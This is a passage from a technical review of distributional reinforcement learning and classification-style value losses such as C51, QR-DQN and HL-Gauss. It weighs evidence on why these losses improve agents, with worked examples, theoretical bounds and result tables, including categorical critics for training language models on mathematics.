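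To test how each loss affected the encoder's features, Liu and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted linear models to predict the body's position and movement, which the agents had never observed directly. Features trained with self-prediction but without observation prediction tended to be better for recovering the body's current state, while those trained with observation prediction but without self-prediction were generally better for predicting its next state after an action. The complete agent, which used both losses, came close to the better version at recovering the current state and often fell between the two at predicting the next one.

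In the linear theory, by contrast, both losses act on a single matrix Φ, and the predictors have no layers of their own that could reduce conflict between the losses. The theory can explain why two losses compete for a few shared features, but it does not describe an agent that has separate features for states and state-action pairs, each shaped by different losses.

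## Predicting the whole distribution of future reward

Distributional reinforcement learning gets its additional training targets from the reward itself, whereas self-prediction and reconstruction give the encoder targets other than the reward. The network predicts how likely each possible return is, rather than only the expected return.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Returns vary because the agent's actions, the environment's transitions and sometimes the rewards are random. If Z(x) is the random return from state x under a fixed policy, then

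Z(x) =ᴰ R(x) + γZ(X′)

where X′ is the random next state and =ᴰ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

In the two-state example with a reward of 1 in A, the return from A has a mean of 6.79 and a standard deviation of 2.21. It varies because the agent sometimes leaves A early and sometimes stays for a long time. The return from B has a mean of 3.21 and the same standard deviation. This spread comes from chance in the environment and the policy, and would remain even if the agent knew both perfectly.

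Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) proved in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that repeatedly applying the right-hand side turns any initial guess into the true distribution if the policy is fixed. The guarantee fails if the agent also improves its policy. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so an agent that breaks ties inconsistently can alternate between them. The predicted distribution then alternates forever, although its mean stays at 0.

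### C51: fixed returns with adjustable probabilities

Bellemare and colleagues built an agent, C51, by changing the output and loss of DQN. For each action, C51 predicts the probabilities of 51 possible returns, called atoms, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. The head outputs one number per atom, and a softmax function turns these numbers into positive probabilities that add up to 1. After a move from x to x′ with reward r, training has four steps:

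1. Compute the mean return of each action in x′, Σ_i z_i p_i, where p_i is the probability of atom z_i, and choose the action with the highest mean.
2. Move each atom z_j of that action's distribution to r + γz_j, keeping its probability.
3. Split the probability of each moved atom between the two nearest fixed atoms, with the larger share going to the nearer one. This step is the projection.
4. Treat the resulting probabilities m_i as a constant target, and reduce the cross-entropy −Σ_i m_i log p_i.

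Suppose there are only two atoms, 0 and 10, and the agent observes a complete return of 3.4. The projection gives atom 0 a probability of (10 − 3.4)/10 = 0.66 and atom 10 a probability of 3.4/10 = 0.34. This preserves the mean, since 0.66 × 0 + 0.34 × 10 = 3.4, but turns a single value into a distribution with a standard deviation of 4.7. With C51's 51 atoms, 3.4 lies halfway between the atoms at 3.2 and 3.6, so the standard deviation is only 0.2.

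The projection also preserves the mean when the target comes from another prediction. Suppose the prediction for the next state gives probability 0.5 to each of the atoms at 0 and 10. If the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, the atoms move to 1 and 10. The projected target puts 0.45 on 0 and 0.55 on 10, so its mean is 5.5, the same as the mean before projection, 1 + 0.9 × 5. The mean changes only if a moved atom falls outside the range, because the projection then puts all of that atom's probability on the nearest end.

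### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities with adjustable returns

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed this design. Their agent, QR-DQN, predicts N returns θ_1, …, θ_N for each action and gives each a probability of 1/N. The prediction θ_i estimates a quantile, the value that the return falls below with probability

τ_i = (2i − 1)/2N

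With N = 2, the two levels are 0.25 and 0.75.

The quantile loss penalises errors in the two directions differently. An estimate that is too low by u costs τu, and one that is too high by u costs (1 − τ)u. At τ = 0.75, an underestimate costs three times as much as an equally large overestimate, so the estimate rises until only a quarter of the returns exceed it. If the agent stores its estimates in a table, the update is

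θ_i(x) ← θ_i(x) + α[τ_i − share of the targets below θ_i(x)]

where the targets are r + γθ_j(x′) for j = 1, …, N.

Suppose the estimates are 2 and 8, the targets are 1 and 10, and α = 0.1. Half of the targets lie below each estimate, so the lower estimate changes by 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.025 and the upper one by +0.025. The new estimates, 1.975 and 8.025, still have a mean of 5. Ordinary TD learning would have moved the mean to 5.05, because the targets have a mean of 5.5. The quantile update uses only the signs of the errors, not their sizes.

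QR-DQN uses 200 quantiles and a smoothed version of the loss. Unlike C51, it does not need a range of returns chosen in advance. Dabney and colleagues compared the agents on 57 Atari games, using each agent's best evaluation during training. A score of 100% is human level:

| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 24 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 40 |
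| QR-DQN | 915% | 211% | 41 |

The medians are more informative than the means, which a single game can distort. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1,010% for C51, then corrected it because episodes in one game, Atlantis, had run past the usual time limit. QR-DQN uses a different optimiser from DQN, so the gap between those two is not entirely due to predicting the distribution.

### Why predict more than the mean?

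Both agents choose actions using only the mean, so it is puzzling that predicting the rest of the distribution helps. Atari games also have little inherent randomness. Bellemare and colleagues explain that returns can still look random to the agent because its policy keeps changing, different situations can look alike, and its predictions are only approximate.

One of several suggested reasons for C51's success is that its probabilities serve as auxiliary predictions. Suppose one state always leads to a return of 5 and another leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability. An encoder trained only on the mean can give both states the same features, because both have a value of 5. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) points out that an encoder trained on the distribution has to distinguish them. The distinction could become useful later if a change of policy gives the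 two states different values.

The gradients also differ. With a single value head, the features of all states move along the same line at any given moment. If C51's head computes the input to the softmax for atom i as φ(x)·w_i, a gradient step moves the features of x in the direction

Σ_i (m_i − p_i)w_i

This direction depends on the whole distribution, so different states can move in different directions. The features can also keep changing after the predicted mean is correct.

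The extra outputs help less when the agent has found no reward. Every return is then zero, so all states have the same target and the loss does not train the encoder to distinguish them. Random cumulants avoid this limitation. C51 nevertheless did well on two games with sparse rewards, Venture and Private Eye, which led Bellemare and colleagues to suggest that distributions help information about rare rewards spread.

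Unlike the other auxiliary objectives, distributional learning can change the agent's value estimates even if the features never change, because C51 and QR-DQN compute the mean from the same outputs that predict the distribution. Random cumulants and self-prediction have their own heads, so they can affect behaviour only through the encoder. Testing the auxiliary-prediction view therefore requires knowing what distributional learning does without a trainable encoder.

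### When the mean predictions are identical

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compared two learners that receive the same experience. One learns values, and the other learns distributions whose means initially equal those values. If the means still match after every update, both learners assign the highest value to the same actions and their value estimates have the same variance, so any advantage of distributional learning would have to come from something else.

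In a table, the simplest distributional update is a mixture:

new distribution = (1 − α) × old distribution + α × target distribution

Mixing two distributions averages their means with the same weights, so the mean of the predicted distribution follows the ordinary TD update exactly. For example, if atoms 0 and 10 start with equal probabilities, their mean is 5. The earlier target has probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34, and a mean of 3.4. Mixing it in with α = 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.516 and 0.484, and a mean of 4.84. Ordinary TD also gives 5 + 0.1 × (3.4 − 5) = 4.84.

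Lyle and colleagues extended the result to gradient updates that reduce the squared Cramér distance, which adds up the squared differences between two distributions' cumulative probabilities. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, had already connected this distance to C51's type of algorithm, whose projection finds the closest distribution on the fixed atoms. The results depend on what the gradient adjusts:

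| Representation | Distributional update | Do the means stay equal? |
|---|---|---|
| table | exact Bellman update, any distribution | yes |
| table | mixture with a projected target | yes, if the atoms cover all possible returns |
| table | gradient on cumulative probabilities | yes, if the atoms are also evenly spaced and the step size is rescaled |
| fixed features, linear outputs | gradient on cumulative probabilities | yes, if the atoms are one unit apart and the predicted probabilities add up to 1 |
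| table | gradient on individual probabilities | not always |
| nonlinear outputs | gradient on the weights | not always |

In the linear case, some predicted "probabilities" may be negative, because a linear function can output negative values. The proof works because the mean is linear in the outputs and the outputs are linear in the weights.

The choice between cumulative and individual probabilities matters even when predictions are stored in a table. Suppose the predicted probabilities of atoms 0, 1 and 2 are 1/3 each, while the target probabilities are 1/2 for 0 and 1/2 for 2. Both distributions have a mean of 1. A gradient step on the individual probabilities reduces only the probability of atom 1, so the probabilities no longer add up to 1 and the mean falls below 1.

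For nonlinear outputs, Lyle and colleagues construct an example with atoms −1, 0 and 1. The prediction gives each atom a probability of 1/3, and the target puts all the probability on 0. Both means are 0, so ordinary TD would change nothing, but one distributional step moves the predicted mean away from the correct value, to about −0.05. The input features are fixed, so the example shows what a nonlinear output can do but provides no evidence about learned features.

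These equivalences do not cover C51 itself, even in the tabular case, because its softmax makes the mean a nonlinear function of the weights. They also do not cover QR-DQN, whose mean stayed at 5 in the earlier example while the TD estimate moved to 5.05.

### Fixed and learned features in experiments

Lyle and colleagues first checked the theory in a 12 × 12 grid world. With the same random seed, Q-learning and the distributional learner that adjusted cumulative probabilities performed identically. A learner that adjusted individual probabilities did better than the other two on some seeds and worse on others.

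They then used two control tasks: CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a two-link pendulum. The features were fixed Fourier functions of the state, 624 of them in CartPole, and only a single layer of weights learned. Three agents shared the same replay memory and most other settings, and each used its best step size:

- DQN-lite predicts action values with a squared loss.
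- C51-lite predicts a softmax distribution with a cross-entropy loss.
- S51-lite predicts probabilities as a linear function of the features and reduces the Cramér distance.

DQN-lite learned fastest on both tasks, with a larger lead on Acrobot. With fewer features, the distributional agents did poorly, but DQN-lite could still perform both tasks with a second-order basis (80 features in CartPole). In theory, S51-lite should match DQN-lite when it adjusts cumulative probabilities. Lyle and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting weights, which gave predicted probabilities that did not add up to 1.

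The ranking changed when they replaced the fixed features with a two-layer network trained together with the output layer. C51 generally did better than DQN, although both eventually reached the same score. S51 had more trouble reaching that score in CartPole and fell far short of it in Acrobot.

Lyle and colleagues conclude that the benefits come mainly from better learning in the network's earlier layers, together with C51's softmax. The reversal supports this, because C51-lite had the same softmax and loss as C51 but no advantage with fixed features. However, S51 also trained its network to predict a distribution and did worse than C51, so a richer set of predictions was not enough on its own. The evidence is limited to two small tasks, and in CartPole the agents with learned features used a different optimiser because DQN often diverged with plain gradient descent. *Distributional reinforcement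 learning with linear function approximation* (2019), which introduced S51, concludes that a better-behaved loss cannot be the only reason for C51's success.

### When quantiles estimate the mean better

Quantile methods can improve value estimates even without features. In *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied the tabular version of the quantile update, called QTD, and estimated the mean by averaging its quantiles.

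They compared QTD with ordinary TD in nine small environments, which combined three kinds of transition (a deterministic cycle, sparse random transitions and dense random transitions) with three kinds of reward (deterministic, Gaussian and exponentially distributed). QTD used 128 quantiles. They tried many learning rates for both methods, made 1,000 updates per run and repeated each run 1,000 times. At the best learning rates, QTD had a lower squared error than TD in every environment with random transitions, including those with deterministic rewards. In the fully deterministic environment, TD was far more accurate.

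The update rules explain much of this pattern. If an unusual reward produces an error of 100, a TD step with α = 0.1 changes the estimate by 10, while QTD changes each quantile by at most 0.1. Rare extreme outcomes therefore change QTD's estimates much less, and its advantage was substantial when the rewards had infinite variance. Without randomness, large errors are useful information, and TD can correct them in a single step with α = 1, whereas QTD cannot because its steps do not grow with the error.

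The drawback is bias, because the average of a few quantiles can differ from the mean. If the return is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the mean is 1. Two quantiles, at levels 0.25 and 0.75, are both 0, so their average is 0. With 128 quantiles, the average is about 1.02. Rowland and colleagues proved that with m quantiles and rewards between R_min and R_max, the error that remains after convergence is at most

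(R_max − R_min)/(2m(1 − γ)²)

For m = 128, γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, this bound is 0.39. In practice, 16 quantiles did about as well as 128 on the main set of environments, but a single quantile did worse than TD in several of them.

To test whether bounded steps were the whole explanation, Rowland and colleagues built a variant of QTD that replaces the next state's quantiles with their average. It keeps the bounded steps but learns only the randomness of a single move instead of the full return. The variant was generally less accurate than QTD, and in several random environments it was also less accurate than TD. In the cycle with Gaussian rewards, neither quantile method has any bias, so the difference must come from noise in the updates, and the variant's updates often had several times the variance of QTD's. Learning the distribution of the full return therefore reduced noise in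 a way that bounded steps alone did not.

Each state in these experiments has its own table entries, so none of the improvement can come from shared features. A higher score for QR-DQN is therefore not enough to show that its encoder has learned better features. The same explanation does not apply to C51, because its tabular counterparts often have exactly the same mean estimates as TD.

### Bounds for small costs and small variance

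Jin, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved that learning a distribution need not require more data than learning its mean when the features are fixed and linear. Once the number of atoms is large, adding more does not increase the number of samples their algorithms need. The theory of quantile methods is less complete, and *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls their statistical foundations relatively underdeveloped.

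In some tasks, learning the distribution gives a better guarantee. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that minimises costs totalling between 0 and 1 per episode. Let V\* be the expected cost of the best policy. Over K episodes, typical bounds on the agent's excess cost grow in proportion to √K. The paper's bound grows in proportion to √(KV\*) plus a term of order log K. With 10,000 episodes and V\* = 0.01, √K is 100 and √(KV\*) is 10.

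The improvement comes from an inequality for any two distributions f and g on the interval from 0 to 1, with means f̄ and ḡ:

|f̄ − ḡ| ≤ √((f̄ + ḡ) D(f, g))

D measures the difference between the distributions, and fitting the distribution by maximum likelihood keeps it small. If D is 0.01 and the two means add up to 1, then under this bound the means can differ by at most 0.1. If they add up to 0.01, they can differ by at most 0.01. For the same D, the bound therefore guarantees a more accurate mean when costs are low.

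The algorithm in this analysis receives a class of candidate distributions in advance, keeps those that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and acts on the most optimistic of them. It does not train an encoder by gradient descent. The class must contain the Bellman update of each of its members. In one version the features are unknown, but the algorithm still receives a set of candidate features that includes the right ones. The guarantee therefore comes from how the agent fits its predictions, not from features that improve during training. It is also far from a prediction for deep agents, since searching the remaining candidates is NP-hard and the log K term has a constant of 18,000H² for episodes of H steps.

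Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler distributional algorithm on three one-step decision tasks: pricing houses, rating insurance risks and classifying images. It had lower average costs than two methods that fit only the mean, one using a squared loss and the other, FastCB, using a cross-entropy loss. FastCB has essentially the same small-cost guarantee as the distributional algorithm, so the guarantee cannot explain why the distributional algorithm did better than FastCB.

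Guarantees based on variance do separate the two approaches. Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024), in *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, proved bounds for distributional learning that improve as the variance of the return falls. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the rates for different losses. With n samples, the excess cost falls in proportion to 1/√n in the worst case for all of them:

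| What the agent fits | Rate when the best cost is small | Rate when the variance is small |
|---|---|---|
| mean, squared loss | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| mean, cross-entropy loss | 1/n | 1/√n |
| full distribution, maximum likelihood | 1/n | 1/n |

The faster rate for small variance requires the stronger assumption that the candidates include the true distribution, not just the true mean. QTD's advantage showed the opposite pattern, since it was largest in noisy environments and disappeared in deterministic ones. The two results do not conflict because they concern different algorithms, but a statistical explanation for one distributional agent may not apply to another.

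## Why distributional and classification losses help

Unlike DQN, C51 predicts the distribution of the return and trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) kept the cross-entropy but dropped the return distribution. Their agent beat C51 on Atari, which suggests the loss matters more than the distribution.

### A histogram around one number

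Their loss, HL-Gauss, comes from Imani and White (2018), in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*. It starts from DQN's ordinary target y, which is the reward plus γ times the highest action value at the next state, and turns this number into a histogram:

1. Divide a fixed range of returns into bins of width s, with centres z_1, …, z_m.
2. Centre a normal distribution with standard deviation σ on y.
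3. Give bin i the probability F(z_i + s/2) − F(z_i − s/2), where F is the cumulative distribution function of that normal distribution, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The rest works as in C51, with a softmax output over the bins, a cross-entropy loss and the predicted mean as the value estimate.

Suppose the bins are centred at 0, 1, …, 10, σ is 0.75 (Farebrother and colleagues' default is 0.75 bin widths) and the target is 3.4. The bins at 1 to 5 then get probabilities of about 0.01, 0.11, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.07, and the mean is still 3.4. A simpler encoding, the one-hot target, puts all the probability in the nearest bin, which changes 3.4 to 3. Another simpler encoding, the two-hot target, is C51's projection of the single number and splits the probability between the two nearest bins, here 0.6 on 3 and 0.4 on 4.

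The designer chooses the histogram's width, so the width doesn't reflect how much the return varies. In the earlier example, one state's return is always 5, and the other's is 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second return is still random at the next state, HL-Gauss gives both states the same target, centred on 5 (ignoring discounting), because it uses only the mean of the next state's prediction.

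### Results in deep agents

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN with each loss on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. HL-Gauss scored higher than squared error on about three quarters of the games, and at least 10% higher on half of them. Two-hot targets did worse than squared error overall. The learning rate for C51 and two-hot was four times that for squared error, so these comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of the loss.

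The advantage was clearest in large networks. When one agent learned 63 variants of Asteroids, performance with squared error fell sharply as the network grew, while performance with HL-Gauss rose slightly. For a simulated robot lifting 17 kinds of kitchen object, HL-Gauss raised peak performance by 67%. An 80-million-parameter network trained on stored data from 40 Atari games scored about 45% above the best earlier result, although each setting was run only once.

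Farebrother and colleagues saw no gain when they kept the softmax output but applied a squared error to its mean, so the softmax's ability to keep value estimates within a fixed range probably doesn't explain the difference. When they varied the number of bins from 21 to 201 on 13 games, the best σ stayed about the same in units of return. The useful amount of smoothing therefore seems to depend on the returns rather than the number of bins.

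### Richer features from many outputs

HL-Gauss has one output per bin, so its gradient can move a state's features in many directions, as C51's can. Farebrother and colleagues compared features using the same kind of test as *Proto-Value Networks*. They froze the encoders of trained agents and relearned each game by training only a linear head. Encoders trained with cross-entropy led to better scores than those trained with squared error, and HL-Gauss encoders did best. However, the HL-Gauss agents had also played better during training, so their encoders had probably seen more of each game, and their better features could be a result of better play as well as a cause of it.

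Supervised regression avoids this problem because every network sees the same data. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, extended Imani and White's experiments to four data sets. In one, the task is to predict the position of a CT scan slice in the body from 385 measurements. They trained networks with each loss, swapped the features and retrained only the last layer. The table gives the mean absolute error on test data:

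| Features | Squared-error head | HL-Gauss head |
|---|---|---|
| trained with the head's own loss | 0.176 | 0.098 |
| trained with the other loss, then frozen | 2.537 | 0.187 |
| random and frozen | 9.305 | 2.727 |

A squared-error head's error rose about fourteenfold when it used features learned with HL-Gauss. HL-Gauss also did much better than squared error on random features, which neither loss had shaped. These results suggest that HL-Gauss does not work by producing better features. But the HL-Gauss head is also more powerful. It has 100 outputs and a softmax, so its mean is a nonlinear function of the features, while the squared-error head is linear. The HL-Gauss features may have contained useful information that a linear head could not extract.

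A second experiment tested the auxiliary-task explanation more directly. The network predicted the target with a squared-error head, and an HL-Gauss head served only to train the shared layers. Giving this auxiliary loss more weight did not reduce the error. Predicting higher powers of the target as auxiliary tasks helped little or not at all.

These results are strong evidence against the explanation in regression, but reinforcement learning also has bootstrapped targets and a changing policy. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the benefit for features may be specific to TD learning. There is also some evidence that trained hidden layers matter in regression. With a purely linear model, HL-Gauss did much worse than squared error on four time-series data sets (on one, its error was 0.383 compared with 0.071). With an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, its average error was lower than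 that of squared error on all four.

### Bounded gradients and the scale of the targets

Another explanation is that cross-entropy is easier to optimise. The gradient of the squared error grows with the error. With a softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability, and the absolute values of these differences sum to at most 2, however wrong the estimate is.

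Imani and White used this fact to bound the gradient for the whole network. *XQC* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature has an upper limit for cross-entropy with weight decay, but not for squared error. A high ratio slows learning because a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the shallow ones.

The size of the targets can affect learning speed even if the targets never change. Imani and colleagues trained a network to fit sin(10x) + β, with β equal to 0, 1 or 10, and chose the best of five step sizes for each loss. With squared error, the network learned more slowly as β increased, although adding a constant does not make the function more complicated. With HL-Gauss, it learned equally fast in all three cases.

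Value functions often have such an offset. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the values are 6.79 and 3.21. With γ = 0.99, they become 52.4 and 47.6, so the part the states share grows much faster than the difference.

However, other ways of limiting gradients help much less. On the CT data, HL-Gauss reduced the test error of squared-error training from 0.176 to 0.098, while clipping the squared-error gradients reduced it only to 0.148 and training on the absolute error only to 0.162. Imani and colleagues also rescaled the squared-error targets to between 0 and 1, so the scale of the targets cannot explain the gap. The Atari results fit this explanation even less well, because two-hot targets have the same gradient bound as HL-Gauss but did worse than squared error.

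### Choosing the range of returns

HL-Gauss also does not entirely remove the problem of scale, because the designer has to choose a range for the bins. A range that is too narrow cuts off part of the target, and one that is too wide leaves a fixed number of bins too coarse to represent small differences well. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) gives an extreme example. Its agent guides a solver for optimisation problems, and its value function predicts the number of nodes in the solver's search tree, which spans several orders of magnitude. Bins of equal width were unsuitable, so the paper uses bins centred at −1, −2, −4, −8 and so on.

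Imani and colleagues proved a bound that shows why the range matters. If all the bins lie between a and b, the squared gap between the means of the target and the prediction is at most

2 max(|a|, |b|)² D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the cross-entropy that training can reduce. For D = 0.01, the gap can be as large as 14 if the range is −100 to 100, but only 1.4 if it is −10 to 10.

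In *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Osa and Harada (2026) extended this bound to the error in TD learning and used it to design DySEL, an agent that learns the ends of the range. One penalty narrows the range, and another widens it if too much of the target's normal distribution falls outside. In tests without the first penalty, the range grew without limit. A range wide enough to put every target in the same bin makes the cross-entropy zero, even though the network has learned nothing about the values.

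Chang and colleagues compared DySEL with a fixed range of −100 to 100 on 11 simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. Both agents used TD3 with 128 bins. DySEL did about as well on most tasks and clearly better on some humanoid tasks. The best setting for its width penalty differed between tasks, so DySEL still needs some tuning.

On the humanoid running task, the fixed-range agent improved when Chang and colleagues gave it the final range that DySEL had learned, so some of the difference between agents with categorical losses may come from the choice of range. But a better range does not always help. On two tasks, turning an object with a finger and making a one-legged hopper stand, neither categorical agent clearly improved on plain TD3 with squared error.

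### Noisy and changing targets

Cross-entropy may also cope better with random targets. Researchers often make Atari games less predictable by repeating the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. HL-Gauss beat squared error with this randomness, but when Farebrother and colleagues turned it off, the two performed about equally well and both beat C51. This comparison is the best evidence that noise matters, because it covers all 60 games and changes only the environment.

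A second test added random numbers between 0 and η to the rewards in stored data, with η up to 1. HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error as η increased. But this noise has a positive mean, so even η = 0.1 raises the average reward by 0.05, which can raise the values by up to 5 when γ = 0.99. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of a larger offset, which can slow learning with squared error by itself.

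Robustness to noise cannot be the whole explanation either. When Imani and colleagues replaced some training targets with random values, HL-Gauss was more robust than squared error but less so than absolute error. Without corrupted targets, HL-Gauss clearly beat both on the CT data.

Targets in reinforcement learning also change as the agent improves. To imitate this, Farebrother and colleagues trained an image network on a sequence of five regression tasks whose targets had offsets of 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32. With squared error, the network gradually lost its ability to fit new targets quickly, a problem that can affect any network trained on changing targets. With HL-Gauss, it kept learning well. Each new task also had larger targets, so this test again changes two things at once. Imani and colleagues' sine experiment shows that a larger offset is enough to slow learning with squared error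 even if the targets never change.

The more relevant test used stored Atari data. In Q-learning, the target depends on the action with the highest estimated value, so the policy under evaluation changes as the estimates change. SARSA instead uses the next action in the stored data, which keeps the policy fixed. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared with SARSA. This supports the idea that changing policies are part of the problem, but SARSA also differs from Q-learning in another way. Q-learning takes the maximum over uncertain estimates, which tends to select actions whose values are too high. SARSA avoids this, so HL-Gauss may have lost its advantage because there was less overestimation to correct.

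Voelcker and colleagues compute the targets for the agent REPPO once per batch of new experience and keep them fixed while training on that batch. REPPO's categorical loss, HL-Gauss, still clearly helped, so the targets do not have to change at every update for such a loss to help. They do change between batches, so this result limits the explanation without ruling it out.

### A loss suited to choosing actions

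The remaining explanation concerns what the loss measures. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) starts by bounding the value an agent gives up when it chooses the action with the highest estimated value. In any state, this is at most the absolute error in the estimate for the best action plus the absolute error in the estimate for the chosen one. For example, suppose the best action is worth 1 but the agent estimates 0.9, and it chooses an action that is worth 0.8 but that it estimates at 0.95. It gives up 0.2, which is less than 0.1 + 0.15.

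The average loss therefore depends on the mean absolute error, which can be much smaller than the root-mean-square error. If an estimate is wrong by 0.5 in 1% of states and exact elsewhere, the mean absolute error is 0.005 and the root-mean-square error is 0.05. A guarantee based on squared error can overestimate the loss from rare mistakes.

Training directly on the absolute error would not solve the problem, because its minimum is at the median. An action that pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise would get a value of 0. Ayoub and colleagues instead recommend the log-loss for returns between 0 and 1:

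−y log v − (1 − y) log(1 − v)

where v is the prediction. This is cross-entropy with two bins, one at 0 and one at 1. Its minimum is at the mean, and it penalises small errors more heavily when v is close to 0 or 1.

They construct an example with 100 observations in which this difference matters. A common state, which makes up 99% of the data, always gives a reward of 0.995, and a rare state gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner has to choose between a correct predictor, which predicts 0.995 for the common state and 0.5 for the rare one, and a wrong predictor, which predicts 0.962 and 0.

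There is about an 18% chance that the data contain exactly one observation of the rare state and that its reward is 0. The total squared error is then 0.25 for the correct predictor and 0.11 for the wrong one. Minimizing squared error selects the wrong predictor, which is slightly inaccurate almost everywhere, because it did better on one rare observation. Minimizing log-loss selects the correct predictor by a margin of about 1.7.

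Ayoub and colleagues also tested the losses on balancing a pendulum, using fixed features and 45 separately collected data sets. With the smaller set of features, the log-loss and a categorical loss led to fewer failures than squared error. With the larger set, all three did similarly well, though the log-loss learned fastest. Easier optimisation does not readily explain the difference, because the optimisation methods were guaranteed to reach each loss's minimum. A better encoder cannot explain it either, because the features were fixed.

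This result differs from the earlier finding that C51's advantage disappeared with fixed features. But it comes from a single task in which the best policy achieves the highest possible return. The theory predicts a special advantage in that case, but does not predict one when the best return lies in the middle of the range. The categorical loss was also sensitive to the number and spacing of its bins.

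### Categorical critics for language models

*Start Classifying* (2026) used PPO to train the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve mathematics problems. The model writes a solution and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, estimates the probability of success at each point in the solution. PPO subtracts this estimate from the reward, and the difference determines how strongly it reinforces or discourages what the model wrote. The experiment changed only the critic's output and loss.

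The table shows results averaged over five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts at each problem:

| Critic | Attempts that were correct | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| two bins (log-loss) | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| one-hot | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| two-hot | 17.55% | 45.00% |
| HL-Gauss | 18.74% | 48.06% |

Several of the explanations do not apply well here. The return is always 0 or 1, so its distribution contains no information beyond the mean, and the targets never become large. The log-loss did not increase the share of correct attempts, but this is only weak evidence against Ayoub and colleagues' explanation, because PPO does not use the critic to choose the action with the highest value.

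*Start Classifying* suggests that smoothing the targets may make optimisation easier, though it doesn't present this as a complete explanation. One-hot targets push the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, where a softmax responds very little to changes in its inputs. HL-Gauss avoids these extremes by spreading the target over several bins.

Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. If every target is exactly 0 or 1, a one-hot target is wrong by at most half a bin, or about 0.005 with roughly 100 bins between 0 and 1. One-hot and two-hot critics should then behave almost identically, yet their scores differ by 2.69 points, nearly as much as those of HL-Gauss and squared error. The AIME24 problem set has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises its score in the last column by 3.3 points. But HL-Gauss also did better with a second model, Qwen3-4B-Base (17.18% of attempts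 correct, compared with 15.33%), and on seven question-answering sets that required web searches (47.13% compared with 44.91%).

The critic's estimates provide more direct evidence. The researchers estimated the true probability of success for 7,680 partial solutions, using 256 continuations of each. HL-Gauss's estimates had a 19.4% lower Brier score, a squared-error measure of probability forecasts, than those of the critic trained on squared error. The improvement was largest where success was possible but unlikely. Training with cross-entropy can therefore produce a lower squared error than training on squared error itself, which points to a difference in optimisation or generalisation.

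The paper also emphasises that HL-Gauss balances the size of the training signals for failures and successes. With the squared-error critic, the average signal was −0.60 for failures and +0.23 for successes, while with HL-Gauss both were about 0.46 in size. But an accurate critic would give averages of equal size only when half of the attempts succeed. If a share p succeed, the average signal for failures should be p/(1 − p) times as large as the one for successes.

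### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result when an experiment changes only one factor:

| Explanation | Test | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| richer features | choose actions with a squared-error head and add HL-Gauss as an auxiliary loss; the gain should remain | no gain in regression; none of these studies tried it in a deep agent |
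| target scale | keep rescaling the targets for squared error as the values grow; the gap should close | a gap remained in regression with fixed rescaling; these agent studies lack a matching test |
| noise | add zero-mean noise to rewards under a fixed policy; the gap should widen | the existing reward test also raised the average reward |
| changing policy | fix the policy but keep the values overestimated; the gap should still shrink | the gap shrank with SARSA, which also reduces overestimation |
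| better choice of actions | minimise each loss fully on fixed features; the gap should be largest when the best return is near the end of the range | a gap appeared on one task of this kind, without a comparison task in the middle of the range |

The first test can also be reversed. The agent would choose actions with an HL-Gauss head, but a stop-gradient would prevent that head's loss from training the encoder, which would learn from squared error alone. If the agent kept its advantage, better features could not be the main reason for it. If it lost the advantage, then the advantage came from how the HL-Gauss loss trains the encoder, either by putting more information in the features or by making the encoder easier to optimise.

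## Whether better features cause the gains

The conventional explanation makes two causal claims, that an auxiliary loss changes the features and that the changed features raise the reward. Studies of simplified models and trained networks provide plenty of evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to test because an auxiliary loss changes the whole course of training along with the features.

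### Other ways an auxiliary loss could help

Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, distinguish between an auxiliary loss that leads the encoder to features it would never have found otherwise and one that leads it to the same features sooner. An auxiliary loss could speed up learning in this way by supplying a gradient even when there is no reward, making the updates less noisy, or helping training escape a poor local minimum.

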